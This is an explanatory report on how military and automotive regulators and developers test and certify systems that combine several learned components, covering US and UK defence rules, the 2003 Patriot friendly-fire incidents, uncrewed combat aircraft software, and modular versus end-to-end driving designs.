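Armed forces also approve their own weapons. The US Department of Defense sets the requirements for a weapon, pays for it, tests it and decides whether to field it, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration does not buy the airliners it certifies. But the department separates some of these roles. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E, is independent of the services that buy weapons and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense.

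### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. For example, the law bans weapons that an armed force cannot direct at a specific military objective. Each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish them. The article binds the United Kingdom but not the United States, which has not ratified the protocol but requires a legal review of new weapons under its own policy.

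A lawyer reviewing a weapon with several learned components needs evidence about the whole weapon. Suppose one model detects vehicles, a second distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones, and a third tracks them. If the tracker could swap the labels of two vehicles that pass each other, the lawyer would need to know how often the complete system mislabels a vehicle, and in which conditions, which the second model's test score would not measure.

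Lawyers must also decide when a change calls for another review. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if a modification alters its function. Retraining a model can change what a weapon recognises without visibly changing the hardware, so the engineers have to tell the lawyers when they have retrained one.

### System safety under MIL-STD-882E

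MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, is the US military's standard for system safety. After engineers have rated and reduced the risks, a named official has to accept whatever risk remains. A mishap that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. Under the standard's example figures, a catastrophic mishap is a high risk if its probability over the life of one item is at least one in 1,000, and a serious risk if the probability is between one in a million and one in 1,000. Only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk.

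Suppose each truck drives for 20,000 hours before the army retires it, and any collision with a pedestrian could be fatal. At the target of one collision per 10 million hours, the probability over the truck's life is

20,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.002.

The truck would therefore be a high risk even if it met its target. If the army retired it after 5,000 hours, the probability would be 0.0005 and the risk would fall to serious.

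For software, the standard instead combines the severity of the possible harm with the amount of control the software has, and uses the result to set the amount of analysis that engineers must do. If software could kill someone and nothing could intervene in time, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. An independent safety mechanism, such as a runtime monitor, does not reduce this work when the possible harm is death.

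Analysing a learned component's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends mainly on its parameters. If the required analysis is incomplete, the programme must record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. A learned component may therefore pass this stage because an official accepted the uncertainty, without anyone having reduced it.

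The standard addresses combined components through separate tasks for analysing hazards within a subsystem, across the whole system and its interfaces, and among several systems that operate together. An analyst would have the best chance of finding the dusk crossing in the second task, the system hazard analysis. But each programme chooses which tasks to write into its contracts, so an auditor should check that the integrator's contract includes this one. An analyst who rated the truck's classifier alone might require too little analysis of it, because it affects braking without sending commands to the brakes.

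### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised defences against missile attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need these reviews.

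The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both must also work against opponents who adapt, and testers must look for emergent behaviour that complex environments could cause. These requirements apply to the complete weapon, so they cover the effects of one model on another, but the directive gives no method for testing those effects.

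The directive also requires testers to examine a weapon again if its behaviour changes, including through machine learning. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A programme office might not count a detector that draws tighter boxes as a substantial change, although such a detector caused the truck's 6.8 m error.

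Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need an update and that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Combining several learned components can make it hard to tell which definition a weapon fits. Suppose an operator selects a target, the tracker loses it behind a building, and the classifier then identifies a vehicle on the far side as the same one. If the classifier is wrong, software has in effect selected a new target, even though the designers intended the operator to make every selection. The error rate of the tracker and classifier together therefore affects whether the weapon behaves as its legal category assumes.

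Policies other than the directive are also changing. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" military force. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, under the strategy, the CDAO, the department's AI office, must make sure existing AI policy guidance is consistent with the strategy.

### Developmental testing and task-based certification

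Developmental testers look for faults while engineers can still correct them fairly cheaply. The two 2025 guidebooks cover combined components in the most practical detail, including advice to join them step by step, but programmes can depart from this guidance. In the guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense points out that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers. The driver of an ordinary truck might notice a pedestrian whom a warning system had missed, but the uncrewed truck has no driver, so the people who test its tracker and predictor together have to make up for that.

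The guidebook also lists task-based certification among its methods. Testers certify a machine for individual tasks, each under stated conditions, and add tasks as evidence accumulates. Armed forces already qualify people in a similar way, such as when a driver passes a test to operate a particular vehicle in particular conditions. The truck's certificates might look like this (all details invented).

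| Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move between bays in a closed depot | Daylight, walking pace | Certified |
| Follow a crewed truck | Daylight, paved roads | Certified |
| Drive alone between depots | Daylight | More staged encounters needed |
| Drive alone between depots | Dusk | Refused because the truck did not brake for people crossing |

This approach suits bundles because testing a task requires running all eight components together, so the result reflects how they interact. An army could also start using the truck in the depot without waiting for evidence about public roads.

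A person who can do two tasks can usually switch between them, but a learned system may not be able to. Suppose a self-driving truck is following a lead vehicle that breaks down, and the truck's software starts new tracks for every object when it changes from following to driving alone. The truck could pass the tests for both tasks and still lose the tracking history of a person who is crossing at that moment. Testers should therefore treat each switch as a separate task. Six tasks would have up to 30 switches, because the truck could change from each task to any of the other five.

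Updates create a similar problem. All four entries in the table depend on the camera detector, so replacing it would put every certificate in doubt. If the inventory lists all the dependencies, the integrator could use it to decide which tasks to retest.

### Operational testing under Manual 5000.101

Operational testers examine whether a system works in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. Their rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the most explicit of the US documents about bundles of models. The manual states that a system "will likely include multiple models", each with its own data and training process. The overall test strategy must consider each model and the models' combined outcomes. Testers must also evaluate how a model interacts with other components and with its human users, and describe any emergent behaviour.

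The manual separates two kinds of test data. Developers and testers share one set so that they evaluate a model consistently. The testers keep a second set to themselves. It contains no examples from the other data sets, represents realistic operations, and includes unfamiliar conditions and possibly erroneous inputs.

For a bundle, the testers' private data should also cover the same scenes for every component, so that they can count the people both of the truck's detectors miss. The motion predictor's private set would need broken tracks as well as clean ones.

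To deal with split ownership, the manual also calls for test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give testers access to training data, trained parameters, software emulations and interface documents. With such terms, testers could examine Supplier A's classifier directly instead of relying on its test report.

Testers also have to consider attacks on the data, the models and the sensors. Once the system is in service, they must help detect changes in the input data and return to an earlier version. The programme needs criteria for when to retest.

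The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. According to the manual, the department will update it when test procedures for these methods mature. If the truck's trajectory planner had been trained with reinforcement learning, the manual would cover the other seven components but not the one that determines whether their errors lead to a collision. The manual also sets no minimum for "combined outcomes", so the testers must decide how many joint tests are enough.

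### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for the teams that develop and use AI. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams assess risks throughout a system's life. The document focuses on who must assess and accept those risks, and gives no method for calculating the combined error rate of several models.

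JSP 936 works alongside older British rules that require a safety case for a military system. A British version of the truck would therefore need an argument that its components are safe together. An assessor could look for that argument and check what supports it. The US manual gives testers more detailed instructions about data and models, but the evidence can be spread across a hazard analysis, a senior review and several test reports. The 2025 guidebook recommends bringing such evidence together in assurance cases, which are similar to safety cases.

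The Nimrod was lost despite having a safety case. After the inquiry into the loss, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. The authority is part of the ministry but separate from the people who buy and operate the aircraft, so its oversight is more independent than self-approval but less independent than an outside regulator's.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

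Integration failures in weapons predate machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US-operated Patriot air-defence systems, which ran conventional software, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The pilot of a US F-16 later mistook a Patriot radar for a threat and fired on it. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

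British investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew lacked some of the communications that could have given them more information about the surrounding airspace, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence.

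The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles, having engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. But it found three problems that contributed to the friendly-fire incidents:

- The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly.
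- The various air-defence systems did not share and match their information well enough to give crews a reliable picture.
- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

The third arrangement made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have no time to check each target. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, and several units could observe the same flight. It concluded that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a death. A test with a few hundred aircraft would probably not have exposed a failure that occurs once in a million observations.

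Testing had nevertheless exposed one of the causes: the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The people responsible for each system could assume that the others would catch its failures, as the truck's component owners might. The board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions. That helps only if operators have information that does not come from the faulty part of the system, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little of it.

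### Interchangeable software for uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly with its crewed fighters. It wants to be able to combine one company's aircraft with another company's mission software, which turns a pilot's broad instructions into actions. The connection between the aircraft and the software follows a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

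In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reported semi-autonomous flight tests of RTX Collins software on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on Anduril's YFQ-44. The Air Force argues that the standard lets it buy from more companies, install better software quickly and avoid being "locked into a single solution or a single vendor", as Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, put it. Competition could also help safety, because if one supplier failed to correct a dangerous fault, the Air Force could replace its software and keep the aircraft.

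The announcement contains no test results. It describes each program on a different aircraft, so those flights do not show that either aircraft can switch between the two programs. Testing that would require running Collins's program on the YFQ-44 or Shield AI's on the YFQ-42.

Even a successful switch would resolve only some safety questions. The table shows which ones a standard interface can resolve and which ones testers would still have to examine.

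| What the standard can settle | What testers must examine for each pairing |
|---|---|
| The format and units of each message | Whether both companies interpret a confidence value in the same way |
| Which commands the software can send | How quickly and accurately this aircraft carries them out |
| How sensor reports reach the software | What errors this aircraft's sensors and detectors make |
| How each side reports a fault | Whether the two sides' safe responses conflict |

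Suppose, with invented figures, that the standard requires an aircraft to begin a turn within 1.5 seconds of a command. One aircraft takes 0.5 seconds and another takes 1.2 seconds, so both comply. Mission software trained on the first aircraft has learned to turn away from a neighbouring aircraft just early enough to leave 30 m to spare. If the same software controls the second aircraft and the gap to its neighbour is closing at 50 m/s, the turn begins 0.7 seconds later and 35 m closer, which is more than the margin. The software depends on a response within 0.5 seconds, but the standard guarantees only 1.5 seconds. A complete contract would state both figures and so reveal the mismatch before any flight.

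Moving software between aircraft can also change the model. Engineers sometimes compress a model or convert it to another format so that it runs on a different computer, and Manual 5000.101 tells testers to consider the effects. Two copies of the same mission software may therefore behave differently even when both aircraft supply identical data.

With a standard interface, these tests take less work. Testers can send the same recorded messages to every program and log the replies in one format. They can also compare two programs' responses to the same scene and investigate any difference. Engineers call this differential testing, and it would miss errors that both programs make. The number of program-aircraft pairings still grows quickly. Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, reports that a third company's aircraft flew in 2026 and that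 the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. If all three aircraft accepted both programs, there would be six pairings. With three versions of each program and each aircraft, there would be 54.

A YFQ-42 crashed in April 2026. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, company president David Alexander traced the crash to a glitch in a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. His explanation is not evidence of a fault in A-GRA or the mission software. But mission software relies on the aircraft's flight controls, and a valid command can still lead to a crash if the autopilot carries it out badly. Testers therefore can't establish that a pairing of mission software and aircraft is safe just by checking that its messages follow the standard.

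In June 2026 the Air Force cleared the programme's first aircraft for production (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). In October an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to an Anduril aircraft in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A YFQ-42 later fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay, which Stassis (2026) describes as a first for these aircraft in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

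The missile's target was digital. Such a test can safely check the steps from command to launch, but it provides little evidence about how the sensors and recognition software would handle a real opponent. The test also came after the production decision. Early production lets the Air Force learn from aircraft in use, but if testers later find an interaction fault, the Air Force may have to correct it in aircraft it has already bought.

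### Fewer testers and unfinished AI oversight

Testing every pairing requires staff, and the department has been cutting the staff who oversee the tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff and stop any work that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its counts of authorised civilian positions in each area add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the earlier total as 126 positions, 106 of them filled, so GAO's counts may not include the whole office.

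DOT&E also reduced the number of programmes it oversees by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors. GAO found that the changes had simplified some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

This affects Manual 5000.101 because DOT&E's power to approve departures from the manual covers the programmes on its oversight list. If a weapon with several learned components left the list, the manual would still apply, but DOT&E's approval power would no longer serve as a check on whether the programme had tested the components together.

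Weapons on fast-track programmes are a particular concern. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of one fast-track route. GAO has since asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and suggested that DOT&E may need more secure workspace to oversee the classified ones.

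A second GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, covers the department's responsible AI policies, which are meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. It reports 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. The CDAO leads the policy, and the services and agencies are responsible for carrying it out. By February, the CDAO's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A working council that helps the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

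GAO asked ten military organisations about one use of AI each. The projects include weapons, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. EconoTimes reports that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. GAO acknowledges that ten cases are too few to show how common these gaps are.

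Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two answers that bear on weapons with several learned components. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This suggests that the people who need the access described in Manual 5000.101 do not always get it. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where an integrator might most need them because few outsiders can check the work.

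The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. But CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the empty positions during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

### Independent testing and the pressure for speed

Those who want faster approval argue that delay also harms troops, who have to do without a useful weapon in the meantime. In his order to DOT&E, Hegseth described some of its work as redundant and said that it slowed the delivery of the best systems. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. His January 2026 strategy puts AI development on a wartime footing. In *Under new management*, Williams (2026) writes that in July Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports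 directly to senior leaders.

There are also technical reasons for speed. If a company updates its mission software every two weeks and a full test takes three months, the tested version is about six updates old by the time the testers report. An opponent may also have changed tactics by then, so an old weapon that passed every test could be less safe for its users than a new one with a shorter test record. Manual 5000.101 reflects part of this argument by requiring operational testing to keep pace with development.

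In an earlier review, GAO recommended that the department involve testers from the start, test in repeated rounds, and use digital twins, which are detailed simulations linked to a real system. The department fully agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the department's research office planned to work with DOT&E on revising the relevant policies.

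Critics of the staff cuts worry mainly about independence. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials accept that a smaller DOT&E could speed up fielding, but warn that the department could lose essential independent oversight. A programme office has a schedule and a budget to defend, and for a bundle it may also have eight favourable component reports. Someone without a schedule or budget to defend therefore has to ask for the joint test, which could delay the programme.

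In a 2025 paper on military AI, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue more broadly that technology companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ideas of "AI safety" and used fears of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. Nuclear and other safety-critical systems already had thresholds for acceptable risk. The two researchers believe that society, not the companies developing the technology, should decide openly whether to relax such limits when lives are at stake.

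The two sides disagree more about who can stop a weapon that has not passed than about testing in repeated rounds. Automated tests can quickly check whether an update has brought back a known fault, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as they can. Once someone had discovered the truck's dusk crossing, these tests would catch it after every update. Finding the next such interaction takes people who understand several components and have the time and access to test them together. GAO's staffing figures show that the department has cut the independent staff who could tell whether the faster tests cover the right combinations, which weakens the case for relying on faster testing alone.

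## Several narrow models or one large model

Each component an integrator adds creates more combinations to test and more places where one model can process another's output incorrectly. A single large model would have fewer of both, so replacing the truck's eight learned components with one might make the truck easier to certify. Companies that build driving software disagree about this, partly over performance (how safely the vehicle drives) and partly over auditability (how well an outsider can establish what the system does and why it failed).

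### Modular, end-to-end and mixed designs

A modular design, such as the supply truck's, splits driving into stages such as perception, prediction and planning, and passes defined outputs from one stage to the next. Developers train an end-to-end model as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. In a mixed design, a large model outputs a proposed action, and a separately built checker can override it.

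*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces end-to-end driving to ALVINN, a 1989 system in which a network with just 29 units in its middle layer turned a small camera image and laser distances into a steering direction.

Many current end-to-end models still have internal stages. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes two influential ones, UniAD and VAD, which link perception, prediction and planning in a single network. The stages exchange large arrays of learned numbers, called features or embeddings, instead of labelled boxes. The number of stages therefore matters less to an auditor than whether a person can read what passes between them.

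### What narrow components offer

An integrator can give a narrow component its own requirement, such as the camera detector's limit of one missed person in 1,000 encounters. Readable outputs also let engineers check safety rules. As Zheng and colleagues point out, engineers write these rules about objects and distances, not about pixels or a network's internal features. For example, checking that a truck stays 2 m from a person requires an output that gives the person's location.

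Readable outputs also make faults easier to isolate, because an engineer can correct one output and rerun the rest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, head of AI at Tesla, which abandoned modular design, as saying that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug".

These advantages depend on engineers being able to reason about each part separately. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current modular assurance methods will reach their limits in fully autonomous vehicles, where the reasoning can become circular. The reasoning about the truck may be circular in this way, because its detector is accurate only if the planner brakes gently, and the planner can brake gently only if the detector is accurate.

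### HYDRA and local validity

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) argues for another kind of narrow model. Unlike the truck's components, which each do a different task, these models all predict how a physical system will behave, but each works in different conditions. One model might predict how a vehicle brakes on dry asphalt and another how it brakes on ice.

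Spotorno and colleagues argue that if one large model covers every condition, training it further for ice can change its predictions for dry roads, so the earlier tests on dry roads may no longer count as evidence. Making the model larger also does not reveal where it stops being valid. They therefore propose basing the evidence on small models, each of which engineers have validated within a stated domain. They limit this proposal to systems whose conditions a finite set of such models can cover.

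HYDRA, their reference architecture, has three parts:

- A library of specialists, which engineers do not retrain after validating them.
- A "Governor", which decides how much weight to give each specialist at any moment.
- A monitor, which looks for conditions that no specialist covers and can hand control to a fallback, as in the Simplex design.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the specialists' predictions,

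ŷ = π₁S₁(x) + π₂S₂(x) + … + π_K S_K(x),

where Sₖ(x) is the prediction of specialist k for input x, and the weights πₖ add up to one.

The weights the Governor gives the specialists can cause a failure even when every specialist is right. Suppose the truck, travelling at 15 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road but only 1.5 on ice (an invented figure). With the half-second delay, it needs 30 m to stop on the dry road and 82.5 m on ice. If the Governor is uncertain and weights the two specialists equally, the combined prediction is 56 m, which is wrong for both surfaces. If the truck braked on ice based on this figure, it would overrun by about 26 m.

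Spotorno and colleagues allow blending only where the mixture makes physical sense and engineers have shown that every mixture is safe. They also calculate how sharply the blended prediction can change when the input changes. With fixed weights, it can change no faster than the prediction of the most sensitive specialist. If the weights depend on the input, the limit becomes

L_max + B × L_π,

where L_max is the sensitivity of the most sensitive specialist, B is the largest size of any specialist's output, and L_π measures how fast the weights change. In the braking example, both specialists could give constant answers and the blended distance would still move from 30 m to 82.5 m as the weights shifted.

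To add a specialist, engineers must show that the existing library is not accurate enough for some condition and that the new model is accurate enough, by a margin they set in advance. They then retest the Governor and the monitor. The paper also states which results would count against its claims.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A limited set of local models can cover the conditions | More specialists or larger ones do not give better accuracy for their cost |
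| Engineers can set the monitor's threshold from past extreme errors | Extreme errors occur more or less often than predicted, or the prediction changes with the method's settings |
| The monitor recognises conditions outside the library | It accepts new conditions, or keeps rejecting familiar ones |
| The system stays useful | The fallback is in control most of the time, or recovery takes too long |

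Nobody has yet reported the results of these tests for HYDRA, so it remains a proposal. Even if it passed, it would not necessarily earn approval. Spotorno and colleagues use "certifiable" to mean only that an assessor can inspect the evidence. A record of each specialist's version and domain helps organise a safety case, but it does not show that the specialists fail independently, because they may share sensors, training data, hardware and the Governor. The builder still has to analyse those common causes of failure, trace the safety requirements and test the complete system.

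HYDRA would help with only some of the truck's problems. The integrator could add a classifier for dusk without retraining the one for daylight, and so keep the daylight test results. But the tracker would still start a new track whenever a label changed, and switching classifiers as the light faded could change the label of a person halfway across the road.

### What one model offers

Hand-designed interfaces can discard information that later stages need. As Kapse notes, a detector typically passes on a box and a label but not the surrounding scene. The truck's tracker placed a child 14 m too far away because it received only the height of a box and assumed the person was an adult. A model trained to drive directly from images could learn to use the child's proportions, because it would not have to reduce the child to a box. *Comfortably Stuck* gives this loss of information as a reason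 for passing features between stages, and adds that doing so limits the build-up of errors.

Joint training uses an error in the final path to correct the whole network. The truck's integrator trained the motion predictor separately, so the predictor learned to correct for the detector's boxes being 10 per cent too tall, and its predictions were wrong once the detector improved. If the two had been trained together, each would have adjusted to the other.

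A single large model also has fewer version combinations. Eight components with three versions each give 6,561 configurations, compared with three for one model with three versions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's earlier collections of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. An NVIDIA safety report likewise says a unified model helps avoid overcomplicated pipelines. Tesla's reason for using a single model was that engineers could not write down every judgement a driver makes. Teslarati reports Elluswamy's example of animals on the road, which may be about to cross or may stay put.

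### Interactions inside the network

Even with joint training, the parts of the network that respond to shapes, movement and light are still entangled, in Sculley and colleagues' sense. Suppose the truck used one large model and also held its speed at the dusk crossing. The log would contain images and a planned path, with no label to correct or track to repair. An auditor could change the images and see whether the path changed, but could not easily find which step inside the model had gone wrong.

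Investigators could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded a label and a forecast at each moment. An end-to-end model might not have made the same mistake, since it would not necessarily have had a rule for discarding an object's history. But if it had hit the pedestrian for some other reason, investigators would have had much less evidence of the cause.

Developers can reduce this difficulty. According to Teslarati, Tesla has built tools to make its network easier to interpret, including one that reconstructs the surrounding scene in three dimensions within milliseconds. This can show that the network had the information it needed, but the planned path may not have depended on that information. Developers can also target a weakness without knowing which part of the network causes it. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes adapting openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model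 that could follow a lane but not turn at junctions. Sideways failures outnumbered frontal collisions by at least 2.5 to one, so the researchers aimed further training in simulation only at the car's sideways movement.

Having fewer versions also saves less work than it appears to. When the integrator replaces the truck's camera detector, it can use the inventory to decide which other components to retest, but retraining a single model may change any of its behaviours, so the integrator has to retest them all.

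Using one large model also changes the problem of split ownership. A company that trains its own end-to-end model no longer needs to ask eight suppliers for data, but a vehicle maker that buys the whole model may be unable to inspect the one component that makes every decision. This could soon be a practical problem, because OTPP, an investor in the British company Wayve, says that people will be able to buy cars with Wayve's end-to-end software from 2027.

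### A large model with a separate checker

The mixed design is meant to keep the benefits of joint training while giving an assessor a smaller component to examine. Suppose the truck had one large model and a checker with its own lidar, and the model failed to react to a person in one hazardous encounter in 1,000. If the checker missed at most one person in 1,000 even in its worst condition, and the two failed independently within each condition, both would fail in at most one encounter in a million, which is the truck's target. The integrator could support these limits with about 33,000 staged encounters, 3,000 for the model and 30,000 for the checker across ten conditions. Testing the model alone against the target would take 3 million.

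The calculation depends on how separate the checker is from the model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts exchange embeddings but which also outputs readable objects and road features. Another layer in the car checks each path the model proposes. Waymo calls this layer independent and says that it enforces physical limits and traffic laws, but also that it is based on AI. In the earlier post, Waymo says that the driving model produces signals for checking paths. If the checker relies on those signals, it could miss a person whom the model also fails to represent. Waymo doesn't report in either post how often the model and the checker fail together.

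Waymo's testing raises a similar concern. The company uses an AI "Critic" to look for bad driving so that the driving software does not evaluate itself. However, Waymo adapts the same underlying model to make the driving software, the simulator and the Critic. Adapting the model to each role may remove some shared weaknesses, but an assessor would need tests to show that it had.

A diagram in a product brief by NVIDIA (2025), which supplies chips and software to carmakers, shows two complete systems side by side, an end-to-end model and a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails send either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan to the vehicle's controls. NVIDIA calls the perception and planning stack that sits beside the end-to-end one "safety-certified" in its current product description. In a 2026 post about robotaxis, it describes the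 guardrails as deterministic and rule-based, which should make them easier to verify than a learned checker. But the guardrails still need data on where people are, and if that data comes from the modular stack, someone has to assure that stack too.

A checker also catches only the kinds of mistakes its builders wrote rules for. Waymo describes a rare situation in which a vehicle is burning ahead but the lanes are clear. A checker that looked only for obstacles in the planned path would let the car drive past the fire. Waymo relies on a large vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, to suggest another route.

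### What the developers offer as evidence

Each company recommends the design it sells, so their documents are more useful for their evidence than for their verdicts on competitors. Tesla gives the most figures. It wants the European Union to approve its driver-assistance system, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), under a procedure that allows exemptions for new technology. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for the exemption, calls the system's learned driving "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and offers statistics about the complete system instead of arguments about its parts.

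Drivers covered nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025. Major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Test drivers covered another 793,000 miles in eight European countries, and Tesla attributes no collisions on those drives to the system's performance. In more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, the system passed over 99 per cent and had no safety-critical event.

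These results describe a car and an attentive driver together, because the driver can intervene. By the rule that n failure-free trials support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, the European distance shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the car and its test driver have at most about one such collision per 264,000 miles.

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparison does not account for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. Suppose that, with or without the system, cars have one collision per million miles in clear weather and four in rain. If 95 per cent of the miles with the system are in clear weather, but only 70 per cent of the manual miles are, the overall rates are 1.15 with the system and 1.9 without it. The system would appear 39 per cent safer without being safer in either kind of weather. Selection would have to be stronger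 than in this invented example to account for Tesla's largest differences.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the evidence. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep its European safety file sealed. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation that found the evidence thinner than Tesla claims. The Netherlands and seven other countries had nevertheless approved the system by October. EU member states may vote on it on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* that the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) published on 1 December 2026.

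Wayve also takes an end-to-end approach. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that a developer cannot just add data and hope that errors disappear. He says the design must be functionally safe and support a "robust behavioral safety case", which is an argument based on how the whole vehicle behaves. Wayve has also worked on an assurance framework tied to operating domains, which IUK Business Connect describes as suitable for both separate AI components and end-to-end systems. An assessor would need the completed safety case to judge whether this approach works.

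Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, argues for specialised models. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, along with several kinds of sensor and a set of safety rules that engineers write instead of training a model to learn them. The company's *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026) accepts that end-to-end models can drive in an adaptable, human-like way, but says their decisions are hard to interpret, validate or modify. It argues that modular designs fit regulation better.

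Even so, a modular design does not make a demanding safety target testable. In May 2024 Mobileye said its target was ten million hours of driving between critical interventions, as long as the truck must go between collisions. The company would therefore have the same difficulty showing that redundant parts fail independently. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, by its chief technology officer and chief executive (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), argues that the time between failures does not settle whether a vehicle is safe enough.

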